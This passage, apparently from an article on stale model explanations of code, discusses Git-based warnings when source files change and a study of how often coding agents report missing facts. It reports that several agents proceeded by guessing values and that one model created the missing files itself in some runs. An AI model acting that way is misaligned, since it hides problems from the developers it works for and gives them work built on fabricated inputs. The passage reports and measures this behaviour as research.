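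Ordinary tests don't check explanations, but an agent could test the claim that reports are plain text by sending one to a test account and inspecting it. This is practical for a single claim about one function, but much harder for an explanation of how several parts of a system work together.

An application can show the date of the code snapshot that the model learned, to warn developers that an explanation may be out of date. The date alone doesn't identify which parts are wrong. The application could give a more useful warning by using Git to check whether the files behind the answer have changed since that date. For `send_report`, it would show that `notify/mail.py` changed on Tuesday.

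This warning would cover all four errors in the running example, but it would also appear after a cosmetic edit. Developers may start to ignore the warnings if most of them are unimportant. The warning would also miss a change in another file. For instance, if `send_report` reads its default format from a settings file, reports could become PDFs without any edit to `notify/mail.py`.

**Declining to answer.** A model can also say that it lacks the information it needs. Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a set of coding tasks required and counted how often agents reported that they couldn't proceed:

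| Model and agent | Runs in which it reported the problem |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

In the other runs, the agents went ahead without the facts, for example by guessing values. Haiku created the missing files itself in three of its eight runs. The numbers are small, but the difference between always reporting the problem and never reporting it is too large to be chance.

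Stale answers are harder to catch. An agent can discover that a file is missing, but a model that learned an older version of the code may have no information showing that its answer is outdated. Letting the model decline to answer therefore works best when the application also gives it a list of files that have changed since its snapshot.
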